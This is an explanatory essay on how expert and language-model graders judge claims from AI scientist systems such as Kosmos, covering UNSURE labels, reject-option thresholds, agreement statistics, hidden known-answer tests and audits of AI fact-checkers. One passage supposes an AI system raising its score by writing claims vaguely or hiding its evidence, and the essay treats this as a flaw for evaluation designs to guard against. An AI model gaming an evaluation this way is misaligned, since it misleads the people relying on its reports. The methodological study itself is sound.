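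Missing information is hard to classify. In the rubrics, it means information missing from the claim, such as which mice the claim covers. But the grader of the membrane lipid claim also complained of too little information, and meant measurements missing from the summary.

Missing information is sometimes easy to find. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade research reports written by AI systems. One task allowed only sources from before May 2024, and a report relied on a study dated only "2024". The model identified the missing month and gave the report 4 out of 5 for keeping to the time limit. A search then showed that the study had appeared on 27 September 2024, and the model lowered the score to 3. A grader who answers UNSURE because of such a gap should write down what is missing, because someone may be able to find it quickly.

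Even a reworded UNSURE label can mix gaps in the grader's knowledge with gaps in the evidence. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had experts check claims about scientific figures and gave them a third option, "I cannot verify this specific example". Its sample question shows two CT scans, from February and October 2015, and claims that a scan eight months after a single dose of chemotherapy shows stable disease. An expert might choose the third option because they rarely read CT scans, or because no scan can show how many doses a patient received. A radiologist could read the scans but still couldn't confirm the number of doses from them.

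The rubrics also allow UNSURE when a data analysis result is "unclear", but require the literature to be "completely inconclusive". If published studies lean slightly one way, a grader who follows the wording should choose SUPPORTED or REFUTED, though the same amount of doubt about a data analysis result would justify UNSURE.

### The correlation with a p-value of 0.3

Mitchener and colleagues publish no example of an UNSURE answer, but all three of their REFUTED examples are close to UNSURE. The grader of the carnosine claim found little evidence for parts of it, and the grader of the lipid claim didn't have enough information. The data analysis example is the most useful because the grader reported a number.

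Kosmos reported a very strong, significant negative correlation between carnosine and the proportion of certain membrane lipids in the warm mice. The grader found only a slight one, with a p-value of about 0.3, and suspected that values had been mixed up.

There is a good case for UNSURE. The group had only five mice, so a p-value of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.58 (assuming the usual Pearson correlation), which isn't small. By Fisher's approximate method, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to +0.61, so the true correlation in mice like these could be very strongly negative, zero or positive. A grader who reads the claim as a statement about mouse biology has learned almost nothing, and the rubric lists insignificant results under UNSURE. The grader also couldn't see Kosmos's code, so they had to infer the mix-up, though the inference was probably a good one.

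The case for REFUTED is that the claim describes a result in this dataset. Kosmos wrote that the correlation *was* strong and significant. With five mice, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and −0.58 is well short. If the grader's analysis is right, Kosmos's sentence is false, even if the correlation does hold in mice generally.

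The published SUPPORTED example suggests that graders did read claims as statements about the dataset. Kosmos had claimed that the weakened correlation between betaine and carnosine was no longer significant. The grader reproduced that result and chose SUPPORTED, although the rubric, applied literally, would have required UNSURE because the result was insignificant. An insignificant result can confirm a claim, contradict it or leave it open, depending on how the claim is worded. The rubric would be clearer if it reserved UNSURE for results that don't settle the claim.

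REFUTED is the right label for the sentence Kosmos wrote. If Kosmos had written only that carnosine tends to be lower in warm mice with more of these lipids, the same analysis would justify no more than UNSURE.

### Same belief, different label

Two graders can agree on how likely a claim is to be right and still choose different labels. Research on pattern recognition, where a program may decline to classify an input that is too difficult, explains why. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when to decline. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, give a simple version, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong decision, d for declining, and 0 for a correct decision.

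If p is the grader's probability that the claim is right, the expected costs of the three labels are:

- **SUPPORTED:** 1 − p, the chance that the claim is wrong
- **REFUTED:** p, the chance that the claim is right
- **UNSURE:** d, whatever the truth

The grader should choose the label with the lowest expected loss, which is UNSURE whenever p lies between d and 1 − d. Suppose two graders both think a claim is 70% likely to be right, so SUPPORTED has an expected loss of 0.3 for each. The one with d = 0.4 should choose SUPPORTED, because 0.3 is less than 0.4, and the one with d = 0.2 should choose UNSURE.

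| Cost of UNSURE (d) | Range of p for UNSURE | Label at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% to 90% | UNSURE |
| 0.2 | 20% to 80% | UNSURE |
| 0.4 | 40% to 60% | SUPPORTED |
| More than 0.5 | None | SUPPORTED |

Bartlett and Wegkamp point out that d is also the highest chance of error someone will tolerate. A grader with d = 0.4 will give a definite label even if it has a 39% chance of being wrong.

Graders don't need a precise probability to use the rule. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, they only need to know whether the probability is above the threshold, which is 80% for a penalty of 0.2. A rubric could therefore tell graders to choose a definite label only if they expect to be right at least four times in five. Kosmos graders had no such instruction, so each presumably used their own threshold.

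The simple version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which isn't always realistic. A scientist about to spend a year following up a claim has more to lose from a false SUPPORTED than from a false REFUTED. If the penalty is 1 for a false SUPPORTED, 0.5 for a false REFUTED and 0.2 for UNSURE, the grader should choose REFUTED when the claim has less than a 40% chance of being true, but SUPPORTED still requires more than 80%. Someone screening claims for a cheap follow-up experiment might want a larger penalty for a false REFUTED instead, because it could make them miss a discovery.

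A more serious limitation is that people misjudge probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An overconfident grader, who feels 90% sure when 65% would be justified, will rarely choose UNSURE, even if they mean to be cautious. Riedler and colleagues' annotators were fairly confident even when they split three to two, so an UNSURE option might have gone unused in many of those cases.

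If graders judge their own certainty well, a team can estimate their errors without knowing the right answers. Chow showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it declines to answer at different thresholds. Suppose graders label a set of claims with a tolerance of 20%, then relabel them with a tolerance of 30%, and eight claims change from UNSURE to a definite label. Each new label has a 20% to 30% chance of being wrong, so the change adds about two errors. The team can then decide whether settling eight more claims is worth about two more errors.

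### What could make a grader more cautious

Effort probably has the most influence on whether graders choose UNSURE. Reanalysing a dataset can take hours, while answering "I do not know how to do this analysis" takes a minute. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, UNSURE carries a penalty of 0.4, and the work needed for a definite label counts as 0.15. The grader should then choose UNSURE whenever they expect more than a 25% chance of error, whereas the threshold would be 40% if the label took no work. This effect would be weaker if graders knew that the team would send UNSURE answers back, because they might have to do the work anyway.

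Pay could lead graders to choose UNSURE more or less often. A fixed fee per claim rewards quick UNSURE answers, while a fee for definite labels rewards guessing. Graders who expect an audit of their SUPPORTED labels but not of their UNSURE ones also have a reason to choose UNSURE. But an expert may be embarrassed to admit that they don't know a method, and so guess.

An unfamiliar field mainly affects how likely a grader thinks a claim is to be true, rather than how bad they think a wrong grade would be. A lipid chemist who grades a claim about statistical genetics will often start near 50% and have little reason to move from there. They may also become more cautious, and we can't tell from the label which of the two happened. The rule predicts these effects, but nobody has measured them in the Kosmos graders, and the size of each could vary a lot from person to person.

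Graders don't always default to the uncertain option and may even neglect it. A reviewer for Wu and colleagues compared 80 pairs of reports and judged seven pairs to be ties. The team's automated evaluator could also declare ties, but it picked a winner in all seven. A tie isn't quite the same as UNSURE, because it means the two reports are equally good, but the result shows that a grader can leave a middle option unused where a person would choose it.

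The design of a test can also discourage uncertainty. Ansari and colleagues had a language model score how well the evidence justified each claim's label, and discarded claims that scored 4 or less out of 10 because these generally lacked sufficient evidence. Every remaining claim had a definite answer, so an expert who chose "I cannot verify this specific example" could never match the dataset, even if the scans didn't show what the claim said. If people learn that every claim in a test has a definite answer, they will guess. A test for graders should therefore include some claims for which UNSURE is correct.

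### How the Kosmos team resolved UNSURE answers

When the Kosmos team reviewed the UNSURE answers, they checked whether the expert had been unable to do the analysis or the statement was "malformed or insufficient". If the statement was at fault, they clarified it or supplied more information before asking for a definite label. They don't explain what they did when the expert couldn't do the analysis. The review had no category for cases where the statement was clear and the expert could do the analysis, but the evidence was inconclusive.

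This second round is useful because the team extracted the claims from the reports, and Kosmos shouldn't lose marks for context lost in the process. Adding "in the cooled mice" to the betaine claim, for example, would only restore what was presumably clear in the report.

The drawback of clarifying claims is that graders may judge a different sentence from the one the AI scientist wrote. In an invented example, an AI scientist claims that a drug improves memory in old mice. The grader finds an improvement in one of three memory tests and answers UNSURE, because the claim doesn't specify a test. The team changes it to "improves performance in the water maze", and the grader marks it SUPPORTED. That label is correct for the new sentence, but anyone reading the report still sees the old one, which overstates the result. People who know the original analysis will probably clarify a claim to match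 what it found, so these changes are more likely to raise the score than to lower it.

Mitchener and colleagues don't report how many claims they clarified, or how many of those ended up SUPPORTED. If 10 of the 81 supported claims had started as UNSURE, graders would have accepted only 71 of the 102 claims as first worded, or 70% instead of 79%. One or two such claims would barely change the rate.

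Asking for a definite label has another drawback. In Chow's rule, it is equivalent to raising d above 0.5, so that UNSURE is never the best choice. A grader who thinks a claim is 55% likely to be right must then answer SUPPORTED. Four or five out of ten such labels would be wrong, and in the published results they would look the same as labels the graders were sure of. Clarifying the claim helps only if it moves the grader's probability away from 50%.

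A grader who is still in doubt may also be influenced by a hint from the team. Ansari and colleagues had pairs of experts judge medical claims without seeing a label, and the two experts agreed 65.4% of the time. When other experts were shown the dataset's label with each medical claim, they agreed with it 84.9% of the time. Ansari and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower mental effort of confirming a label. Part of the difference would be expected anyway, because two people who each match the right label 85% of the time, with independent errors, will match each other only about 74% of the time. Some of the rest could be deference to the label. For general science claims, agreement was already 79.6% without a label and was about the same with one (79.2%).

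In the second round, Kosmos graders got the claim back from the people who had built the system, along with new information those people had chosen. This could influence graders in a similar way to a suggested label, although they didn't see one. A different grader who doesn't know that anyone has revised the claim would be better for the second attempt.

### Counting the claims that stay unresolved

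If a team doesn't force a decision, it has to choose how to count the UNSURE claims. Suppose graders mark 72 of 102 claims SUPPORTED, 18 REFUTED and 12 UNSURE.

| Treatment of the 12 UNSURE claims | Calculation | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not supported | 72 of 102 | 71% |
| Leave them out | 72 of 90 | 80% |
| Count them as supported | 84 of 102 | 82% |

The lowest and highest figures, 71% and 82%, are bounds on the share that would be supported if someone later settled all 12 claims and the other labels stayed the same. The 80% figure is correct only if the unsettled claims would be supported as often as the others. That is probably optimistic, because graders are likely to be UNSURE more often about claims that go beyond the evidence. If half of the 12 turned out to be supported, the share would be 76%.

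Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard for recording the evidence behind an AI system's answers. Their main measure divides the fully supported claims by all claims, including those that nobody could assess (71% in the example). They would publish it alongside the share of claims that evaluators could assess (88%) and the share supported among those (80%).

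Ozturk and Aydiner keep every claim in the denominator so that a system can't improve its score by making its evidence inaccessible. The same reasoning applies to vague writing. Suppose the AI scientist in the example rewrites 10 of its 18 refuted claims so vaguely that graders answer UNSURE. If the team leaves out UNSURE claims, the score rises from 80% to 90% (72 of 80), even though the report has become less useful. Supported claims remain 71% of all claims, and the vagueness shows up as a fall in the share of claims that graders could assess, from 88% to 78%.

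The published percentages for Kosmos fit a total of 102 claims, so the team apparently didn't leave any out. Any claims that stayed UNSURE are probably counted among the 21 that failed. That would be cautious, but it would make "refuted" the wrong description for some of the 21.

### Splitting the category

Some label sets separate cases that UNSURE combines. AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real-world claims that fact-checkers had investigated, has one label for too little evidence and another for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The second label would suit the claim that high asporin is a good sign in breast cancer, because the published studies conflict. A reader who saw that label would learn that studies exist and disagree, which is more useful than learning that a grader was unsure.

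Ozturk and Aydiner's proposed rubric separates claims that lack support from claims that evaluators can't judge. A claim scores 2 if the attached evidence fully supports it, 1 if the evidence partly supports it and 0 if it gives no support. The claim gets U, for "unassessable", if there is evidence but an evaluator can't reach a defensible judgement, for instance because they can't open the document or lack the context. A claim with no evidence attached gets a separate mark. Evaluators also record contradictions separately, because a score of 0 can mean either that the evidence conflicts with the claim or that it is irrelevant. Ozturk and Aydiner haven't yet tested the rubric with human evaluators, so nobody knows how consistently people would apply it.

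The same specification includes labels that software assigns from numerical scores. CONTESTED is for claims with some evidence that doesn't fit together well. UNCERTAIN, much like UNSURE, is for claims that match none of the other labels, but it covers a narrower range of them.

Two of the published Kosmos examples, both graded REFUTED, look quite different under these schemes.

| Scheme | Correlation claim | Membrane lipid claim |
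|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| AVeriTeC | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| Knowledge Layer Model | 0, with a contradiction recorded | 0 or 1, with no contradiction |

For the correlation claim, the grader analyzed the data and got a result that conflicts with the sentence. Although Kosmos and the grader got different results, this isn't conflicting evidence in AVeriTeC's sense, because Kosmos apparently used the wrong values. For the lipid claim, the results were too weak to establish that the shift was an adaptation to cold, but nothing showed that it was not. A scientist should drop the correlation claim but might reasonably order more measurements for the lipid claim, and the Kosmos labels don't show that difference.

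The lipid claim also shows that finer labels create new borderline cases. A generous evaluator would give it a 1 because the cooled and warm mice differed slightly, while a strict one would give it a 0 because the adaptation is the main point. The part about protective molecules, which the Kosmos grader couldn't evaluate, would probably get a U if graded separately.

Graders can misuse labels even when the definitions are clear. Wu and colleagues gave their checking model separate labels for "contradicted" and "insufficient material", and told it that failing to obtain a source is not a contradiction. Their audit still found cases where the system had lowered scores because sources were inaccessible. A human grader who can't get past a journal's paywall could easily make the same mistake and choose REFUTED.

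Five or six labels are probably too many for a sample of about 100 claims, because some would apply to only a handful. It would be simpler to keep UNSURE and ask graders who choose it to tick whether the problem lies with them, the evidence or the claim. The team could then pass the claim to another grader if the problem was the grader, publish it as unresolved if the problem was the evidence, or rewrite it and publish both versions if the problem was the claim itself. Ticking a box would take a few seconds and would record much of the information that the Kosmos team had to work out afterwards by reviewing every UNSURE answer.

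## How often expert graders agree, and how often they are right

Several of the published Kosmos labels could easily have been different with another grader. A team can measure how often this happens by having two people label the same claims independently. Mitchener and colleagues report no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how much the 79.4% depends on who did the grading.

Two graders can agree because they made the same mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. To measure accuracy, a team needs *known-answer claims*, whose correct labels it knows in advance. It has to hide these among the other claims so that graders treat them normally.

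### Measuring agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the number of claims to which both graders gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. Its weakness is that graders can agree by chance. If nearly every claim is supported, two people who choose SUPPORTED every time without reading anything will agree on every claim and be right about nearly all of them.

Two common measures correct for agreement by chance. Both use the formula (A − C) ÷ (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measures estimate C differently.

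- **Cohen's kappa** assumes that each grader gives out labels at random, at their own usual rates. For each label, multiply one grader's share by the other's, then add up the products.
- **Gwet's AC1** uses the average of the two graders' shares for each label, m. Calculate m × (1 − m) for each label, add up the results, and divide by the number of labels minus one.

Suppose two graders label 100 claims. Both mark the same 80 SUPPORTED and the same 4 REFUTED. They disagree on the other 16, where each grader marks eight SUPPORTED and eight REFUTED. They therefore agree on 84% of the claims. Each grader has chosen SUPPORTED for 88 claims and REFUTED for 12, so for kappa, the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.789. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or 0.24. For AC1, C is 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.211, and AC1 is 0.80.

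If half the claims are supported instead, the same percentage agreement gives a very different kappa:

| | Most claims supported | Half supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both SUPPORTED | 80 | 42 |
| Both REFUTED | 4 | 42 |
| Different labels | 16 | 16 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| If one grader chose REFUTED, chance that the other did too | 33% | 84% |

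Statisticians call the drop in kappa the prevalence paradox, and some researchers avoid kappa because of it. For this reason, *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) uses AC1 to compare human and AI checks of how completely rheumatology papers report their methods and results.

But the low kappa is informative. In the first column, when one grader refuted a claim, the other did too only a third of the time. The 84% agreement comes almost entirely from claims that both graders accepted, and AC1 doesn't reflect this. Two graders who never read the claims and chose SUPPORTED at random 88% of the time would get a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.73, so an AC1 of 0.80 is not impressive.

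Kappa can also mislead, because it isn't comparable between sets of claims with different shares of SUPPORTED. If two Kosmos graders had agreed on 84% of claims of each type and accepted them at the published rates, kappa would be about 0.35 for data analysis claims and 0.67 for interpretations. A reader could wrongly conclude that interpretations were easier to grade. Publishing the counts, as in the top three rows of the table, is safest because anyone can calculate the other figures from them.

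### Two physicists and one AI agent

Gomez and colleagues had two physicists grade claims from HERA, their agent for measuring quantum devices. Aaron Sharpe, who supervised the project, graded all 151 claims. Sandesh Kalantre graded 56 of them, which contained 212 separate items. These 56 included every final verdict and 30% of the other claims from each session. Neither physicist was told which session a claim came from. As before, the possible grades were correct, partly correct, wrong and unverifiable.

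Before Kalantre started, the team sealed a prediction that the two physicists would give the same grade to at least 70% of the items. Gomez and colleagues found that they agreed on 94 of the 145 items they both scored (65%), eight too few to meet the prediction. Their weighted kappa was 0.38, with a disagreement between "correct" and "wrong" counted four times as heavily as one between neighbouring grades.

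| Type of claim | Items | Same grade | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences from the data | 74 | 57% | 0.34 |
| Decisions about what to measure | 51 | 78% | 0.53 |
| Final verdicts | 20 | 60% | 0.29 |
| All | 145 | 65% | 0.38 |

The physicists agreed much more about whether a measurement was sensible than about what the data meant. This casts doubt on how reliably graders can judge interpretations in the Kosmos scheme, where they judge only the inference. The figure for verdicts is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, since it rests on 20 items.

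Even 65% overstates their agreement, because it leaves out every item that either physicist called unverifiable. Kalantre called 51 items unverifiable and Sharpe 24, but they overlapped on only eight. Sharpe marked 32 of Kalantre's 51 as correct. If "unverifiable" counts as a fourth label, they agreed on 102 of 212 items, or 48%. Sharpe had measured both devices before HERA did and had helped write the agent's library of lab methods, which may be why he felt able to judge more of the items.

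Of the 51 disagreements, 42 were by a single step. Kalantre was more lenient overall, giving the higher grade in 32 cases and the lower in 19. They differed mainly over poor data, for which Sharpe lowered grades while Kalantre only noted the caveat that HERA should have added. On one claim, Sharpe called the underlying fits "terrible" and marked three items wrong that Kalantre marked correct. Sometimes they gave different grades even when they saw the same problem. For example, both thought one dataset was too coarse for the curve HERA had fitted to it, but Sharpe marked the item wrong and Kalantre marked it partly correct. When Kalantre was stricter and left a note, he usually had a specific objection about the physics, such as a conversion between two quantities that "is not simple" in this material.

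The disagreements were also concentrated in one session, in which HERA worked without its library. That session contributed 26 items and 15 of the disagreements, and its overall score was 0.53 under Sharpe's grades and 0.80 under Kalantre's. This affects the study's main comparison, between sessions with and without the library. Gomez and colleagues point out that every session with the library still beat both sessions without it under Kalantre's grades, but the narrowest margin was 0.804 to 0.802, so a single changed grade could have reversed that order.

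### Scientists judging peer reviews

A much larger study found seemingly higher agreement. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated the criticism's significance and, unless they rated it insignificant, also decided whether it came with enough evidence. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists made these judgments independently.

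| Judgement | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer's point is correct | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewer's point is correct | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Evidence is sufficient | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Significance, on three levels | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most of the labels were positive, and conclude that scientists largely agree about which points are correct. That is true of the points the scientists accepted, but kappa gives a better picture of agreement on the points they rejected. If both scientists in a pair rejected human reviewers' points at about the same rate, the published figures imply that each rejected roughly 10%, and that when one rejected a point, the other did so only about one time in five.

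For AI reviewers' points, the same calculation gives a match a little over half the time. Percentage agreement and AC1 are almost the same for both kinds of reviewer, so looking only at those would miss a large difference. The difference may be due to the format of the reviews. Each AI reviewer had to state a main point and attach quotations from the paper, while human reviewers wrote freely, so graders may have found it easier to see exactly what an AI reviewer had got wrong.

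REFUTED is often the label that matters most to someone using an AI scientist's report, because it marks the claims to discard. If Kosmos graders resembled these scientists, a second grader could have overturned many of the 21 failed claims, and would also have failed some claims that passed. To check this, a second person could grade the 21 failed claims mixed with a similar number that passed. This would take much less work than grading everything twice and would test the labels most in doubt.

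The rate at which graders agree also sets a minimum for their average error rate. If each claim has one right label, at least one grader is wrong whenever two disagree, so two graders who agree on 85% of claims have an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The agreement rate sets no maximum, because both graders can be wrong about the claims on which they agree.

### Testing experts with hidden claims

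Huang and colleagues directly measured how accurately experts fact-check AI research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published as first author in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions from their specialty, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

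The test set contained 621 claims, including 143 known-answer claims. Working alone, the students labelled 87 of the known-answer claims correctly (60.8%). They had reported high confidence in their answers.

This result is poor, but it needs careful interpretation because 120 of the 143 claims were false. Rejecting every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, and accepting every claim would have scored 16%. The score therefore mainly measures whether experts notice errors, not how often they would be right about an ordinary report, in which most claims are true.

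Students chose between "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", but the known answers were only "supported" or "unsupported". Huang and colleagues probably counted both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as "unsupported", as they did for automatic fact-checkers, though they don't say so. If they did, the students made 56 errors. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 errors came from rejecting true claims, and at least 33, more than half, came from accepting false ones. The students would then have accepted between 28% and 47% of the false claims.

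If Huang and colleagues instead required an exact match, some of the 56 errors could come from students who saw that something was wrong but chose "inconclusive" rather than "contradictory". That would make the result less worrying, since those students would still have warned the reader.

The way the team made the false claims also limits the result. They altered real sentences from the reports to imitate errors they had seen AI systems make. In one case, they swapped two citations, so that two papers on antibiotic resistance were each credited with the other's finding. A grader who checked the biology but not the citations would have found nothing wrong. In another case, they changed a resistance gene's frequency from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The original sentence was itself not very exact, because it gave a range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and then quoted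 only the top end in words.

These alterations are subtle, and some would do a reader little harm. The true claims were narrow statements with a citation, which should make them easier than average to check. Experts might do better on the errors AI scientists make naturally, or they might do worse, because a natural error can involve a whole chain of reasoning instead of one altered detail. The known answers seem sound. About a month after the labelling, the team showed the students how it had made the claims, and the students confirmed 99.3% of the answers. People who have just been told where an error is tend to agree that it is there, but with agreement this high, few of the answers are likely to be wrong.

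### Auditing a model's objections

After the students had worked alone, Huang and colleagues had them audit the verdicts of AI fact-checkers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The AI fact-checker labels every claim and writes a reason for each label.
2. Where its label differs from the current one, it submits the new label and its evidence as an objection.
3. The expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the objection has better evidence.
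4. The revised labels become the starting point for the next audit, with a stronger AI fact-checker.

Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to about 80% after one audit, 86% after two and 90.9% after three. The students knew that both their own labels and the AI's could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each AI was.

The results of the first audit suggest that the students were weighing the evidence and not just deferring:

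| Student's first label | AI's label | Claims | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

When only the student or only the AI was right, the student ended up with the right label in 51 of 63 cases. But none of the 16 errors they shared were corrected. This weakness is built into the procedure, because experts have no reason to recheck a label when the AI gives the same one. An expert's accuracy therefore depends heavily on having an AI that makes different mistakes.

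Some of the improvement could have come from the students becoming more suspicious. With 84% of the hidden claims false, anything that makes graders reject more claims will raise their score. Suspicion alone can't explain the final result, since rejecting every claim would give 23 errors and the students finished with 13. But Huang and colleagues don't separate errors on true claims from errors on false ones, and no comparison group relabelled the claims without an AI's help. The gain would probably be smaller on a report with fewer errors.

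Auditing takes fairly little expert time once the first labels exist. The three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time, because the number of claims needing attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. In an equivalent audit for Kosmos, each grader would first analyze the claim independently and submit a label, then see a model's strongest argument against that label.

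### A dispute between two sets of experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI systems, each with an official answer that experts reviewed. In July 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse used its PaperQA2 search agent and outside experts to check the answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the answers were contradicted by peer-reviewed papers, 50% were supported, and 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

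The errors probably had two causes. The exam favoured questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers didn't require a full check of accuracy.

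A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the exam team's own later review, which found lower rates of expert disagreement with the official answers. The rate depended a lot on how the team combined the reviewers' opinions.

| Who checked | Questions | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% |
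| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, if one dissenting reviewer is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |

Much of the apparent dispute therefore comes from how the two groups counted. FutureHouse's estimate has a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, so its lower end is almost exactly the 25% that Phan and colleagues get when one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer. The groups also asked slightly different questions, since FutureHouse looked for published evidence against an answer, while Phan and colleagues asked whether experts disagreed with it. A paper can contradict a correct answer, and experts can reject an answer that no paper addresses.

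The two groups objected at similar rates, but they may have objected to different questions. As the peer-review study shows, two graders can each reject 20% of claims and have hardly any rejections in common. Settling the dispute would require comparing the two groups' objections question by question, along with each side's evidence.

The exam's physics questions have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of them and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer.

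Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for testing graders. If 15% of the known answers are wrong, a perfect grader scores 85%, and a grader who makes the same mistakes as the answer key scores higher than one who doesn't. FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. A team that grades AI scientists could similarly keep only the known-answer claims that pass a second, independent check.

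### Why graders disagree

Some disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues had their experts relabel ordinary claims about a month later, with the AI verdicts in view, the experts matched their own earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. Two different experts are unlikely to agree more often than that. Tiredness probably contributes, since the team noticed in a pilot that attention dropped over long sessions. The remaining disagreements mostly have one of four causes.

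**Graders rely on different papers.** A Kosmos grader runs their own search, so two graders may never see the same evidence. Even giving them the same list might not help much. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers rated the relevance of the same 280 papers, and their kappa was only 0.31. A verdict can also depend on a single source, as in an example from Huang and colleagues. A report claimed that a 2024 trial called PILLAR found that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert marked this contradictory, partly because the trial wasn't due to finish until December 2025, which is a weak reason because trials often publish interim results. The expert's better reason was that the press release the report cited didn't mention the trial. A second grader who found an interim paper with the 75% figure would have good grounds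 to accept the finding and fault only the citation.

**Graders can disagree because they read the claim differently.** Another report stated that a research agent was tested on "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions take several steps to answer, and listed three examples. The expert marked the sentence contradictory because one of the three, Natural Questions, consists mostly of single-step questions. A grader who thought the sentence was about which question sets the researchers had used would have marked it supported. This kind of disagreement is less likely when graders answer a narrow question about a single document, as DEER's evaluators did.

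**They set different thresholds.** Sharpe and Kalantre agreed that a dataset was too coarse, but not on how many marks to take off. News fact-checking has similar cases. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, though some remained. A lenient grader might accept the claim as broadly right, while a strict one would reject it because of the word "all". The experts in that study agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on another measure that corrects for chance. Graders can also differ in how much doubt they tolerate before choosing UNSURE.

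**Graders have different background knowledge.** One exam question on metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumes 10 million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so an engineer's answer may depend on which convention they learned. Small differences in specialty can also matter. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more errors when checking a report on retrieval, where a model looks up documents before answering. They also found that a second grader from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

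The label alone doesn't reveal which cause is at work, but a short conversation between the graders usually could. They should keep their original labels on record, since those are the ones that measure agreement, and then work through the possible causes in order:

1. Exchange references and relabel the claim. If the labels now match, the graders had relied on different papers.
2. Restate the claim in their own words. If the restatements differ, the claim is ambiguous and needs rewriting.
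3. Write down how likely they think the claim is to be right. If the probabilities are close but the labels differ, the cause is the threshold, and the rubric should set one.
4. Explain what they know that the other doesn't. If one grader has relevant expertise that the other lacks, their label should probably count for more.

The Kosmos graders' explanations and references already supply most of the material for this exercise, so the team would only need a second grader.

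## Language models as graders

In November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues wrote that no automated method could reliably judge whether a claim was accurate, novel and significant. Their statement is now partly out of date on accuracy. A *model grader*, a language model that assigns the labels, can check a claim against published papers for about a dollar, and in one direct comparison, one did better than specialists. But model graders often miss flaws in data analysis, and they frequently disagree with scientists about a paper's quality and impact. Researchers have tested them least on novelty.

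### How DeepFact's verifier grades a claim

The model grader that Huang and colleagues built, DeepFact-Eval, checks the same kind of research report that their PhD students checked. It takes one sentence at a time:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries that cover different aspects of the claim.
3. It runs the queries on Google, and a cheaper model summarizes the documents it finds.
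4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to get details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can go through one more round of searching.
6. It gives a label with written reasons based on the documents.

The grader uses the same three labels as the students. A sentence is SUPPORTED only if no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. It is INCONCLUSIVE if evidence is missing or conflicts in a way the grader can't resolve.

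The follow-up questions probably make a big difference. GPT-Researcher, another program that plans searches and reads what it finds, accepted 99% of the supported claims in the team's test. Judging by its published scores, it also accepted about three quarters of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval, using the same underlying model, accepted about a quarter of them. Huang and colleagues think programs like GPT-Researcher treat papers on the right topic as support.

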